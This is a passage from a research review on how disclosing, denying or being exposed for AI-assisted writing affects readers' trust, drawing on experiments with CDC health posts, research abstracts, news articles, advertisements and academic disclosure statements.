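The usual explanation is that someone who volunteers a damaging fact seems honest, so people believe the rest of what they say. People may also see the fact itself differently. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited*, found that mock jurors gave the evidence a less damaging meaning when the defence raised it first, even if the lawyer did nothing to play it down. A third idea is that people value information more when it is scarce, so a secret that someone else uncovers seems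 more important than a fact its owner volunteered. For example, "a chatbot drafted chapters 3 to 6" sounds like a description of how the consultant works when she says it, but like a scandal when a former colleague does.

Disclosing first doesn't always work. *Weathering the crisis* found that it worked for an organisation when people weren't explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. In *Softening the blow* (2013), it helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. *Applicants with a Tarnished Past* (2018) describes an experiment on job applicants who reveal past wrongdoing, and according to Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, people found a confession more credible when the truth was unlikely to come out otherwise. A consultant therefore gets the most credit for disclosing AI use when her client was unlikely to find out about it.

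Courtrooms are also an imperfect guide to AI disclosure. A defence lawyer can expect the prosecutor to mention the convictions, but the consultant doesn't know whether anyone will mention the chatbot, so she could lose trust by disclosing something that would never have come out. People also already agree that assault is wrong, whereas her client might see nothing wrong with using the chatbot until he learns that she hid it.

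### Health messages with early and late disclosure

*The disclosure dilemma*, a conference paper by Jacob Long and colleagues at the University of South Carolina, compares silence, denial, disclosure and exposure in one experiment. In December 2024, 1,500 American adults each saw four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health authority. The posts, about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss, were real, and as far as the researchers knew, none had been made with AI.

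One group saw the posts with no mention of AI. Three other groups saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had edited the posts, that AI had generated them, or that AI had played no part. The fifth group saw the same unlabeled posts as the first, then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

Participants rated the credibility of each post and answered two factual questions about it before moving on. They rated the CDC only at the end, so the news could affect only those final ratings. The table shows how ratings differed from those of people who hadn't heard of any AI use. All ratings are on scales from 1 to 7.

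| | AI label on the posts | News report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts | −0.18 | Rated before the report |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.51 |
| Expertise of the CDC | −0.19 (all disclosure groups combined) | −0.19 (same combined figure) |
| Transparency of the CDC | +0.11 (not significant) | Significantly lower than with a label |
| Odds of answering a question correctly | 17% lower | Tested before the report |

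The label made people believe the posts slightly less but left their trust in the CDC almost unchanged. The news report lowered that trust by half a point, or about a third of a standard deviation. The word "edited" did very slightly worse than "generated".

The paper's abstract says that early disclosure preserves institutional credibility, but its introduction says that disclosure made the source seem less trustworthy and less expert. The introduction relies on a 0.18 fall in trustworthiness across all three groups that heard about AI use. Ratings fell by only 0.01 in the two groups that saw a label, but by 0.51 in the group that read the news report. Nearly all of the combined fall therefore came from the news report exposing the AI use, so the abstract is right about trustworthiness. But Long and colleagues report only a combined figure for expertise, so labels may well have made the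 CDC seem less expert, as theory would predict.

According to the abstract, people also retained 17% less information after early disclosure. The 17% seems to be a drop in the *odds* of a correct answer, which makes the loss sound larger than it was. On average, participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly. Cutting the odds by 17% would lower that to about 76%, or roughly one more mistake in every 30 questions. People answered straight after seeing each post, so the result may reflect how closely they read it more than how well they remembered it.

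The label did not clearly make the CDC seem more open. People who saw a label rated the CDC only 0.11 points higher on transparency than people who saw none did, a difference that could be due to chance. The label may have protected the CDC's reputation from later damage without improving it at the time. Trustworthiness ratings hardly changed, so a gain from honesty and a penalty for disclosure may also have cancelled out.

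### The AI or the cover-up?

People learned from the news report both that the CDC used AI and that it had chosen to hide this, so the experiment can't show how much harm the hiding alone did.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, came close to separating the two. They asked 261 people in Japan to read four texts each and rate the author of each one. After each rating, participants learned what percentage of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, and then rated the author again. (AI had written all the texts, with light proofreading.) The more AI was involved, the further the author's perceived trustworthiness, competence and likability fell. Trustworthiness fell further for personal messages, such as thank-you letters, than for factual writing, such as news reports, by about a third of a point per question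 on a seven-point scale.

Participants also explained their second ratings, and Nakano and colleagues sorted 929 of these comments into nine themes, five of them critical. People complained about a lack of warmth, awkward style, doubtful expertise, a lack of effort, and AI use on unsuitable occasions such as an apology. None of the themes was about the author's failure to disclose the AI use. Readers who discover AI use may therefore react mainly to the AI, at least until someone points out that the writer chose to hide it. That would help explain why the news report hurt the CDC but the labels didn't. Both mentioned AI, but only the report accused the CDC of hiding it.

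This comparison is loose, however. Nakano's authors were fictitious, so they never had a real chance to disclose, and people who answer the same questions twice in a row may feel they are supposed to change their answers.

In *The transparency dilemma*, too, exposure by a third party lowered trust more than disclosure did. Schilke, whom Ober quotes, gives the example of someone running the work through an AI detector, and calls exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". A University of Arizona article concludes that being upfront may be the better policy, even though disclosure lowers trust.

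Being found out had the worst results in both sets of experiments. Disclosure did worse than silence for the professors and designers in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, but not for the CDC's trustworthiness. Perhaps people already had settled views of the CDC, and a badge on a post about strep throat wasn't enough to change them. The consultant is probably more like the designer, because her client is paying for work she does herself.

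### Is a denial any better?

Denying AI use did about as well as not mentioning it in the CDC experiment. Posts with no mention of AI scored 0.16 higher for credibility than posts with an AI label, and posts with a denial scored 0.23 higher, but the difference between silence and denial was not significant. People also learned as much from posts with a denial badge as from posts with no badge, so the AI label didn't reduce learning just by cluttering the picture. Carnevale likewise found that an advertising employee did no better by denying AI use than by staying silent.

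In the Japanese experiment, though, many readers were pleased to hear that a text contained 0% AI, and some raised their ratings of the author. They heard this from researchers who seemed to have no reason to lie, whereas a writer who makes the same claim about her own work does have a reason. The readers had also found out that the study was about AI, so human authorship may have seemed more remarkable to them than to someone scrolling past a health post.

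In both the CDC and the advertising experiments, the denials were true as far as anyone knew, and nobody later contradicted them. So the experiments don't show what happens after a false denial is exposed. But even if the client believes her, a consultant who falsely denies using AI gains little or nothing over staying silent, and she risks being caught in a lie. This changes only when the client asks her directly, because refusing to answer would probably reveal that she used AI.

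### The break-even chance of exposure

Whether to disclose depends partly on how likely exposure is. Let S be the client's trust if the consultant stays silent and he never finds out, D his trust if she discloses, and X his trust if she stays silent and someone exposes her. If the chance of exposure is p, silence gives her an expected trust of

(1 − p)S + pX = S − p(S − X)

while disclosure gives her D. Disclosure is the better bet if D is larger, which means that

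p > (S − D)/(S − X)

The numerator is the trust she loses by disclosing, and the denominator is the trust she would lose if exposed. With illustrative scores of 5.5 for S, 4.8 for D and 4.2 for X, she loses 0.7 by disclosing and 1.3 through exposure, so the break-even chance of discovery is 54%. If she lost twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure, it would be 50%. If she lost only slightly more through exposure, she would need to be almost certain of discovery before disclosing became the better choice.

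The CDC experiment provides all three values for trustworthiness, if S is the average for the groups that saw either no mention of AI or a denial. The politician experiment provides D and X but not S, because every group heard about the donation. The last two rows of the table use 7 as the assumed rating of Brian by a group that hadn't heard about it.

| | S | D | X | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
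| Illustrative scores | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 54% |
| CDC, trustworthiness | 5.62 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 2% |
| Brian, plain admission | 7 (assumed) | 4.75 | 3.76 | 69% |
| Brian, with his reasons for confessing | 7 (assumed) | 5.63 | 3.76 | 42% |

The 2% break-even chance of exposure is very imprecise, because the margin of error on the label's effect extends from a gain of about 0.15 to a loss of about 0.17. With a gain, disclosure would be better at any chance of exposure, while a loss of 0.17 would raise the break-even chance to about a third. For expertise, the published figures are consistent with almost any break-even chance. Disclosure would never beat silence if labels and the news report did equal harm, and it would never do worse than silence if the news report did all the harm.

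Schilke and Reimann's warehouse experiment suggests a break-even chance higher than 2%. Disclosure lowered trust in the managing director by 0.43 points. The experiment didn't include exposure, but for the break-even chance to be as low as 50%, exposure would have to reduce trust by twice as much, or 0.86 points.

The chance of exposure is harder to estimate. Most readers can't recognise AI writing, and Dibia cites a study in which training raised readers' accuracy to only about 55%, when guessing gives 50%. Dibia also describes work by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran detection software on 14,419 self-published novels. Books with substantial detected AI text reached top sales ranks, and none of them disclosed AI use. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, richer prompts improved readers' impressions of unlabelled posts that AI had refined,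 but also made the AI easier to detect. A writer who uses AI to make a better impression may therefore also raise her chance of exposure.

This suggests that a reader is unlikely to detect AI use in a well-edited report from its style alone. But a bad reference or a careless colleague could still reveal it. The consultant's client can also keep the report for years and run it through whatever detector is available by then, as Chakrabarty's team did with the novels.

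### Repeated dealings, false alarms and the duty not to deceive

The formula covers a single report, but a consultant who doesn't disclose her AI use takes the same risk with each one. If each report carries a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that the client has found out reaches 40% by the tenth report and passes 54% at the sixteenth. Even so, expecting to write sixteen reports isn't quite enough reason to disclose from the start, because the client trusts her fully until he finds out. On average, he would know about the AI for about a third of the sixteen reports.

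However, exposure may do more harm late in a relationship than at the beginning. The client may start to doubt the earlier reports too, or he may stop hiring her, which would hurt her more than losing a point or two on a scale. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes silence as the rational choice from a purely self-interested perspective, but warns that this short-term reasoning ignores the lasting damage to trust when people eventually discover the AI use.

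The three values can also change with the chance of exposure. If a client thinks he would have found out anyway, he may give the consultant less credit for telling him, as with the job applicants. D then falls as p rises, and a high risk of exposure favors disclosure less than the formula implies.

Managers can also suspect AI use where there was none. Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI* reports that 44% of managers suspected ChatGPT when nobody had used it, although its wording leaves the exact comparison unclear. A writer who used no AI, or who disclosed honestly, can therefore suffer something like exposure. Suppose the consultant says that a chatbot drafted chapters 3 to 6, and a detector then wrongly flags chapter 2. In the illustrative example, if there is a 10% chance of this and the client's trust falls to X when it happens, the expected score for disclosure drops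 from 4.8 to 4.74 and the break-even chance rises from 54% to 58%.

False alarms also give writers who hid their AI use an excuse. If a detector correctly flags a consultant's undisclosed AI use, she can blame the software, and a client who knows that detectors make mistakes might believe her. This could preserve some of his trust, but she would have to lie to him.

Finally, the formula includes only the consultant's potential losses. If she were certain that nobody would find out, it would favor silence whenever disclosure reduced trust at all, however much the client needed to know. Long and colleagues similarly note that, for health messages, silence is the most effective short-term strategy if detection isn't a concern and AI messages work better than human ones, but they call it ethically questionable.

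If the consultant and her client both take it for granted that chatbots write first drafts, she doesn't mislead him by not mentioning it. But if she knows he assumes she wrote every chapter herself, the extra trust she gets by staying silent depends on his mistake. That trust may also lead him to skip checks on chapters 3 to 6 that he would otherwise have made before closing a warehouse.

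## When disclosure costs nothing or raises trust

Labels saying that AI had edited or generated the CDC's posts barely changed how trustworthy people found the agency. A few other experiments report that disclosure did no harm, and some report that it raised trust. But some of these experiments compared disclosure with making readers guess, or a clear disclosure with a vague one, so they don't show whether disclosing is better than saying nothing.

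### Telling readers who are already guessing

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM or Human?* that disclosing AI use increased trust in research abstracts, even when a language model had written the whole abstract. They argue that once readers know from the disclosure who wrote the text, they can stop looking for signs of AI and judge the content.

The study's 69 readers knew machine learning, and most had written or reviewed papers in the field. Each rated three abstracts: one by a paper's human authors, one that the model Llama 3.1 wrote from the full paper, and one that Llama edited. All the papers predated ChatGPT's release. About half of the readers were told how each abstract was produced, and the rest had to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

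| Abstract | Readers who guessed | Readers who knew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

For abstracts written entirely by AI, the gain is 0.03, which is practically nothing. Akpinar and colleagues count it as a gain because the informed readers' average was significantly above zero and the guessing readers' average wasn't. But two nearly equal averages, like 0.54 and 0.51 here, can fall on either side of the significance threshold. The paper reports no direct test of the difference between the two groups for any kind of abstract.

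The gain of 0.40 for human-written abstracts came from readers learning that no AI was involved, so it is better evidence about true denials than about AI disclosure. The gain for AI-edited abstracts also looks substantial. When readers later saw all three versions of an abstract together, 55% of those who knew the authorship chose the edited one, while those who had to guess showed no clear preference. The consultant, by contrast, edited chapters that a chatbot had drafted.

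The same figures also show a disclosure penalty. Readers who had to guess trusted the AI-written abstracts 0.14 more than the human-written ones, while readers who knew trusted them 0.23 less. Knowing who wrote each abstract therefore lowered trust in the AI-written ones by 0.37 relative to the human-written ones. All of these differences are imprecise because there were so few readers.

The guessing group also doesn't represent readers who hear nothing about AI very well. The researchers asked this group how likely it was that a language model had been involved, and then to name the kind of author. A client who opens an unlabelled report isn't asked these questions. Zhu and Molnar found that merely raising the possibility of AI lowered readers' opinion of Alex, so the questions may have lowered the guessing group's trust and may have made disclosure look better by comparison.

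It's less clear that suspicion of AI explains the result. The guessing readers identified 35 of 98 abstracts correctly, which is close to chance, and suspected some AI involvement in 18 of the 32 that people had written alone. But their average estimates of the likelihood of AI involvement ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 on a scale the paper describes as running from 0 to 4. The paper calls these estimates higher than the midpoint, although the midpoint of that scale would be 2. Readers also didn't trust the abstracts they took for human work any more than those they took for AI work. If suspicion of AI had been lowering trust, they should have trusted the abstracts they took for human work more.

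Perhaps not knowing whether AI was used was the problem, or perhaps the questions encouraged people to look for faults. Their written comments are consistent with both explanations. Those who had to guess often commented on odd phrasing and whether the text sounded human, while those who knew paid more attention to missing numbers and results.

The experiment therefore gives some support to the prediction that disclosure works best with readers who are already wondering about AI. It doesn't show that an author gains by raising the subject, because the readers learned about the AI from the researchers, not from an author whose honesty they could reward, and many already had firm views on disclosure. Akpinar and colleagues classed 39% as strong supporters of disclosure. Another 35% were enthusiastic about AI and tended to disagree that authors should always disclose its use.

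### One sentence or a paragraph

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) compared disclosing AI use with not disclosing it. They recruited 40 people from around a research institute to read short news articles from fictional outlets. ChatGPT had either lightly edited the articles or written much of them. The analysis covers 34 participants because the other six missed a disclosure in at least one session.

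Everyone read four articles without a disclosure and then eight with a disclosure. Some saw a single-line disclosure, and others saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, said that a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants rated whether each article was fair, unbiased and accurate. They could also spend a token to see its source, and after each session they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

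| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Tokens spent per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Trust ratings fell significantly only for lifestyle articles with a detailed disclosure. Subscriptions also fell most with detailed disclosures, but the drop was statistically significant only when the disclosure said AI had done most of the writing. Both kinds of disclosure led people to check sources more often.

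The one-line disclosure may not be as harmless as it looks. Judging by the percentages, only 16 people saw it, so one person's change of mind would move a session's subscription rate by six percentage points. The session without disclosures also always came first, so people may have changed their behaviour because they had got used to the task. Participants thought their tokens were limited, and eight said they had used one because they had reached the last article, which could explain part of the increase in source-checking. The order of the sessions can't explain why lifestyle articles did worse with a paragraph than with a line, because both groups read their disclosures in the later sessions.

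The line and the paragraph differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the line mentioned only an extra layer of editing before publication, while the paragraph said that AI had helped with structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Some of the fall in trust may therefore have come from learning about more AI use. The paragraph also praised the outlet's "commitment to transparency and responsible innovation", the kind of moral claim that can make an admission look self-serving. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

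Altay and Gilardi concluded in 2024 that people doubt AI-labelled headlines because they assume that no human oversaw them. If so, the assurance that a person had reviewed the article should have helped. Prajod and colleagues add that the label in Altay and Gilardi's study also made people less willing to share the headlines, whether a person or an AI had written them.

Readers may still misunderstand short labels, but correcting that misunderstanding probably isn't enough to remove the penalty. The disclosure paragraph mentioned human review, yet it did worse than the single line, which didn't. Gentler wording also failed to remove the penalty in the Arizona experiments.

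Naming the sources may work better. Prajod and colleagues describe a study by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon in which readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, even though they rated them accurate and fair. The drop in trust was smaller when the articles listed the sources used to create them. The consultant could likewise say which interviews and parts of the cost model each chapter relies on.

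Of the 34 participants, 22 preferred the paragraph disclosure, 11 preferred the one-line disclosure, and one said it depended on how much AI had done. They liked knowing which steps involved AI and where to report mistakes. Some compared the long version to cookie notices that everyone accepts unread. Eight of the 11 who preferred the line wanted the option to click for more. A short statement that links to a full one would probably suit most participants, but the experiment didn't test one.

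So most people preferred the kind of disclosure that lowered trust, another case of the disclosure paradox. Some of the extra source-checking may reflect interest rather than doubt, since 22 participants said they spent a token because the topic interested them, while 19 mentioned trust.

### Explaining AI's role in an advertisement

Advertisers vary widely in how much they explain about their use of AI. Coca-Cola has used the tag "Created by Real Magic AI", while the fashion company Mango has described its use of AI in detail on LinkedIn. Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, give these examples and conclude from four experiments that advertisers benefit from clearer explanations. The experiments mostly measured whether people liked an advertisement and found its production process credible, which is quite different from whether they trust a writer.

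In the first experiment, 326 people read that generative AI had created an advertisement for a backpack. Half also read that AI had analysed market reports to develop the idea, written the text and produced the images. People who read this explanation liked the advertisement slightly more (4.74 versus 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 7), but the difference could be due to chance.

The main conclusion comes from a different analysis, in which people who found the disclosure clearer also found the advertisement's creation more credible, and those who found it more credible liked the advertisement more. But the researchers didn't control how clear each person found the disclosure, so this pattern doesn't show that clarity increased credibility or liking. Someone inclined to give high ratings could have given them on all three measures.

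The second experiment had 269 participants and added a group who saw no disclosure. The vague and clear disclosures were equally long, so length couldn't explain any difference between them. Average liking was 4.33 without a disclosure, 4.34 with the vague one and 4.44 with the clear one.

This experiment is the paper's best evidence that disclosure can be harmless. The differences are tiny, so it is also evidence against the idea that disclosure is better than saying nothing. But with about 90 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of about half a point.

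Le and colleagues nevertheless report that disclosure indirectly improved attitudes compared with no disclosure, by 0.23 points for the vague statement and 0.36 for the clear one. They traced this effect through perceived clarity and then credibility, which required asking people who had seen no disclosure how well the disclosure explained the making of the advertisement. These people gave an average rating of 1.98 out of 7. A low rating is to be expected when there was no disclosure to rate, and we can learn little from it about how people react when nothing is disclosed.

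The overall differences were only 0.01 and 0.11, so if the indirect gains are real, something else about disclosure must have lowered attitudes by 0.2 points or slightly more. An honesty gain and a disclosure penalty could offset each other in this way. But as with the managing director's letter, the method could produce the same pattern without either.

### The reason given for disclosing

In their third experiment, with 342 participants and a fast-food advertisement, Le and colleagues varied the reason the company gave for disclosing its AI use. One statement said the company was disclosing "on our own initiative", and the other said it was responding to public concerns. Each came with either a bare mention of AI or an explanation of what the AI had done.

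When the company said it was responding to concerns, people who found the disclosure clearer also found the creation of the advertisement more credible. Each extra point of clarity was associated with about 0.32 more points of credibility. When the company said it was acting on its own initiative, the association was 0.08 points and not significant.

Le and colleagues had predicted this. They reasoned that a company that volunteers information already seems honest, so the details matter less, whereas people are warier of a company under pressure and pay more attention to what it says. But if volunteering had made the company seem honest, people should have liked its advertisement more overall, and the stated reason made no significant difference on average.

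This runs against the idea, drawn from signalling theory, that volunteered admissions impress people most. The experiment isn't a strong test of that theory, though, because participants never saw a company choose to disclose something it could have hidden. They read only a claim that the company was acting on its own initiative, which any company can make. The claim only partly convinced them. On a scale where 7 meant fully voluntary, they rated the supposedly voluntary disclosure 4.72 and the other disclosure 4.04.

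The result is more useful for someone whose audience has already raised the subject. If the client reads about the Australian refund and writes to ask the consultant how she uses AI, a vague answer is unlikely to help her much. The experiment suggests he will pay attention to how fully she explains it.

The fourth experiment tested a badge stating that the advertisement's use of AI had been assessed for compliance with the European Union's AI Act. Each extra point of clarity was associated with 0.43 more points of credibility with the badge and 0.17 without it. Clarity was also more closely linked, with the badge, to whether the 238 participants said they would click on the advertisement if they saw it on Facebook.

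However, people who saw no badge read that the advertisement had *not* been assessed for compliance. That sounds like a warning, and most advertisements carry no such statement. Some of the badge's apparent benefit may therefore come from the harm this statement did. The study also had no group without an AI disclosure, so it can't show whether a disclosure with a badge does better than no disclosure.

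Other research on advertising is less favourable. Koning and Voorveld (2025), in *Disclaimer! This content is AI-generated*, showed 304 people an advertisement made with generative AI, with or without a disclosure. The disclosure made people more aware of AI's part in the advertisement and changed how they judged its attempt to persuade them, which lowered trust in both the advertisement and the organisation. But the researchers also found a route by which this change in judgement raised trust. Some people may resent an advertiser's methods while others appreciate being told about them, though an analysis of intermediate steps can't establish that.

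MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports research in which disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, because people assumed the advertiser had made little effort and the product was poor. The drop was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. This fits the legitimacy explanation, since using AI to sell hand-knitted jumpers departs further from buyers' expectations than using it to sell software.

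### What is being written, and who reads it

The kind of writing may explain some of the conflicting results. In the Japanese experiment, Nakano and colleagues used 990 ratings of 18 texts, three for each of six purposes. The social texts were emails to a friend after a long silence, thank-you letters and letters to a friend in hospital. The descriptive texts were encyclopedia entries about an animal, news reports on a natural disaster and guides to new equipment.

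The table below shows the average change per question, calculated from the results of their statistical model, after readers learned how much of a text AI had supposedly written or edited. Answers could range from −3 to 3. The calculation assumes that the model sets the share of AI text and the reader's knowledge of AI at their averages, as the published figures suggest.

| Judgement of the author | Descriptive writing | Social writing |
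|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Caring | −0.41 | −0.92 |
| Likability | −0.57 | −1.12 |
| Competence | −0.64 | −0.34 |

Social writing did worse on every measure except competence. A friend who uses AI to write a get-well letter seems much less caring, but few people were relying on the friend's writing skill. Someone who uses it for a news report loses more standing as an expert. Nakano and colleagues say at one point that AI raised perceived competence in social and persuasive writing, but their model shows only that perceived competence fell less there than in descriptive writing.

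These results suggest that the consultant risks less by disclosing AI help with a factual report than with a condolence letter. Disclosure could still hurt her reputation, because her client is paying for expertise, and descriptive writing did worse on expertise.

Le and colleagues summarise an earlier marketing study with similar results, in which Colleen Kirk and Julian Givi found that companies lost loyalty and recommendations by having AI write emotional messages. The loss disappeared when the message was factual or when AI had only edited it, and it reversed when the AI-written message was compared with one copied from somewhere else. AI use may therefore look worse than careful human writing but better than plagiarism or a stock phrase from a greetings card.

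The pattern is less clear for news topics. In Prajod's experiment, detailed disclosures hurt lifestyle articles but not political ones. In another experiment that Prajod and colleagues describe, an AI label lowered the credibility of both political and non-political news, but made people less willing to share news only when it was political. Participants in Prajod's small study also differed in how interested they were in each topic, so its result may have little to do with lifestyle news itself.

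Readers' comments in the Japanese experiment also depended on how much AI had contributed. Of the 183 comments that described the AI help as appropriate or harmless, 68% concerned texts with less than half AI content, although these made up only 45% of the texts. One reader learned that AI had contributed a tenth of a guide to industrial equipment, assumed it had filled a few gaps, and left the author's rating unchanged. Complaints about laziness were more common for texts with more AI content.

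Many readers didn't mind. Excluding the 58 comments from people reacting to the news that a text contained no AI, 39% were neutral or positive. Some readers praised clearer explanations or shorter sentences. So even where disclosure lowers the average rating, a given reader may not care or may be pleased.

Readers with higher AI literacy (the ability to use, recognise and think critically about AI) were more forgiving. As the share of AI text rose, the author's trustworthiness fell about a fifth less steeply for readers one standard deviation above average at recognising AI, again assuming that the published figures are standardised. The purpose of the text mattered more than the reader's AI literacy.

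This needn't conflict with the Arizona experiments, where people's opinion of AI affected the penalty but their familiarity with it didn't. The Japanese readers rated their own abilities, so the scores may partly reflect confidence and enthusiasm. Readers who praised the AI's work in their comments rated their ability to use AI at 9.9 on average, compared with 4.6 among all readers.

### More trust or better-placed trust

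Higher trust helps a writer's reputation, but readers also need to know when a text doesn't deserve their trust. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, call trust calibrated when it matches what AI can reliably do. For the consultant's client, well-placed trust would mean relying heavily on chapters the consultant checked carefully and less on any she didn't.

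Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, show how far the amount of trust readers place in posts can diverge from the accuracy of that trust. In spring 2024, they asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts about food safety and disease on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 wrote all eight in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated known rumours. Each post appeared at random with or without a red label saying that its content "was detected as being generated by AI".

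The next table gives average credibility relative to true posts with a label, which therefore score zero.

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| True posts | 0.21 | 0 |
| False posts | −0.63 | 0.09 |

Without a label, people rated the true posts 0.84 points more credible than the false ones. The label lowered the ratings of true posts by about 0.2 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.7, which left the two about equal.

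With the label, readers lost the ability to tell good advice from bad. Averaging all eight posts would have hidden this and made disclosure look like a success, because the label raised average credibility by a quarter of a point.

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see AI as objective, which makes false claims sound factual, but also as cold, which makes it seem worse at explaining true ones. A simpler possibility is that people judged the label instead of the post. If they gave anything labelled as AI a middling rating, ratings would fall for true posts and rise for false ones. That would also explain why ratings changed more for the false posts. The researchers had picked rumours that people in a pilot study found fairly unconvincing, so their ratings had more room to rise.

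The result is unusual because AI labels lowered belief in both true and false news in the experiments by Cian's team and by Altay and Gilardi. Lin and Zhang think that more favourable attitudes to AI in China may explain the difference, but their data offer limited support. For food posts, the label raised belief in rumours by 1.42 points among people with relatively few negative views of AI, compared with 0.69 among those with many. For disease posts, the effect on rumours was much smaller and did not clearly depend on these views. With only four false posts, one or two unusual ones could have influenced the result, so the experiment needs repeating with many more.

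The label also implied that someone had detected the AI-generated content, not that its author had admitted it, and the posts showed no author whose honesty readers could judge. The experiment therefore didn't measure how people react to a writer who admits using AI. It does show that a bare statement about AI can make readers worse at judging a text, perhaps because they can't tell from "generated by AI" whether anyone checked it.

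A disclosure that names the drafted chapters and explains how the consultant checked them could help with that. Disclosure may also prompt readers to do some checking themselves. Source-checking increased with disclosure in the news experiment, although participants who spent a token saw only the source's name and headline.

The favourable studies of abstracts, news and advertisements didn't test whether readers could tell reliable content from unreliable. When trust held steady or rose, readers may have been judging the work more fairly, or they may have stopped checking it.

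## Disclosure rules and the incentive to stay silent

Many journals, conferences and platforms now require writers to disclose AI use. These rules don't make disclosure any less harmful to a writer's reputation, so a writer whose answer nobody can check may still say nothing or admit only to minor use. Researchers can study how academics respond to these rules by counting the disclosure statements in published papers.

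### What researchers disclose

Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, looked for disclosure statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to find and classify the statements. It found them in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. ICLR encouraged authors to write a separate section on AI, while EMNLP also let them report AI use in a submission checklist, which may explain part of the gap.

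Few medical authors disclose AI use. The reply letter *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* reports that disclosure rose to at most 6% of submissions to the JAMA Network's medical journals, and that a study of 49 BMJ Group journals found 5.7% in 2024. Yet almost 90% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help by the end of 2025. The contrast exaggerates how many authors break the rules, because the figures cover different periods and many publishers exempt grammar and basic editing from disclosure.

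Even in computer science, authors mostly disclose the AI uses that matter least to their colleagues. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 researchers to rate from 1 to 5 how necessary disclosure was for 21 tasks. The table compares some of these ratings with the share of disclosure statements that mention each task.

| Task | Need to disclose | ICLR statements | EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
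| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Most authors may use AI for editing, but editing is also the least embarrassing use to admit. The figures can't show how many authors generated data with AI and didn't disclose it.

The statements often left out what readers wanted. Of the researchers surveyed, 71% expected authors to take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed things AI had not done, the information respondents cared about least. The respondents had volunteered for the survey, so they may care more about disclosure than most computer scientists do.

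One statement, which a detector flagged as AI-generated, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that a language model only polished the writing and that the authors take full responsibility. The copies make up less than 1% of the ICLR statements, but they show that authors can satisfy a disclosure rule without describing their own work. Authors also get little guidance on what to write. Of 65 leading computer science conferences, 35 had a disclosure policy, and none of the four big professional societies behind many of these policies specified what a statement should contain.

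### Forgetting, minimising and filling in a form

For *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) held design sessions with 11 academics, eight of whom had never written a disclosure statement. Participants often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody could check what authors said. One said they would "keep it high level", and another would "only say it if it was substantial". Participants also worried about what readers would think.

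Not all omissions were strategic. One professor said it would never cross her mind to declare AI help with language, then remembered that she had also used AI to come up with titles.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues then built DAISY, an online form where researchers report how much AI helped with each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading. The form turns their answers into a disclosure statement. Thirty-one academics wrote a statement about one of their own papers, first unaided and then with the form. The unaided statements contained an average of 1.9 of the six elements that publishers ask for, and the automatically generated ones contained 4.4. The share of statements that specified where in the paper AI was used rose from 16% to 81%, and the share that specified how much rose from 13% to 74%.

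One participant first wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar edits and that the authors had written all the content. Using the form, the same participant reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables. Before writing anything, participants had read a definition with instructions to cover what they had used AI for and where in the paper, so a lack of instructions can't fully explain the first disclosure.

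The fuller statements didn't make people significantly less comfortable. Average comfort was 6.7 out of 10 for unaided statements and 8.0 for statements that participants edited after using the form. But nobody had to submit them to a real journal, and the form always came second, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The form also can't help with an author who remembers her AI use and wants to hide it.

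### Writers see less need to disclose than readers do

Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 Americans to each imagine one scenario, as either the reader or the writer of a text, and say whether disclosure was necessary. Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of saying yes. If 80% of readers thought disclosure was necessary, for example, about 45% of writers would.

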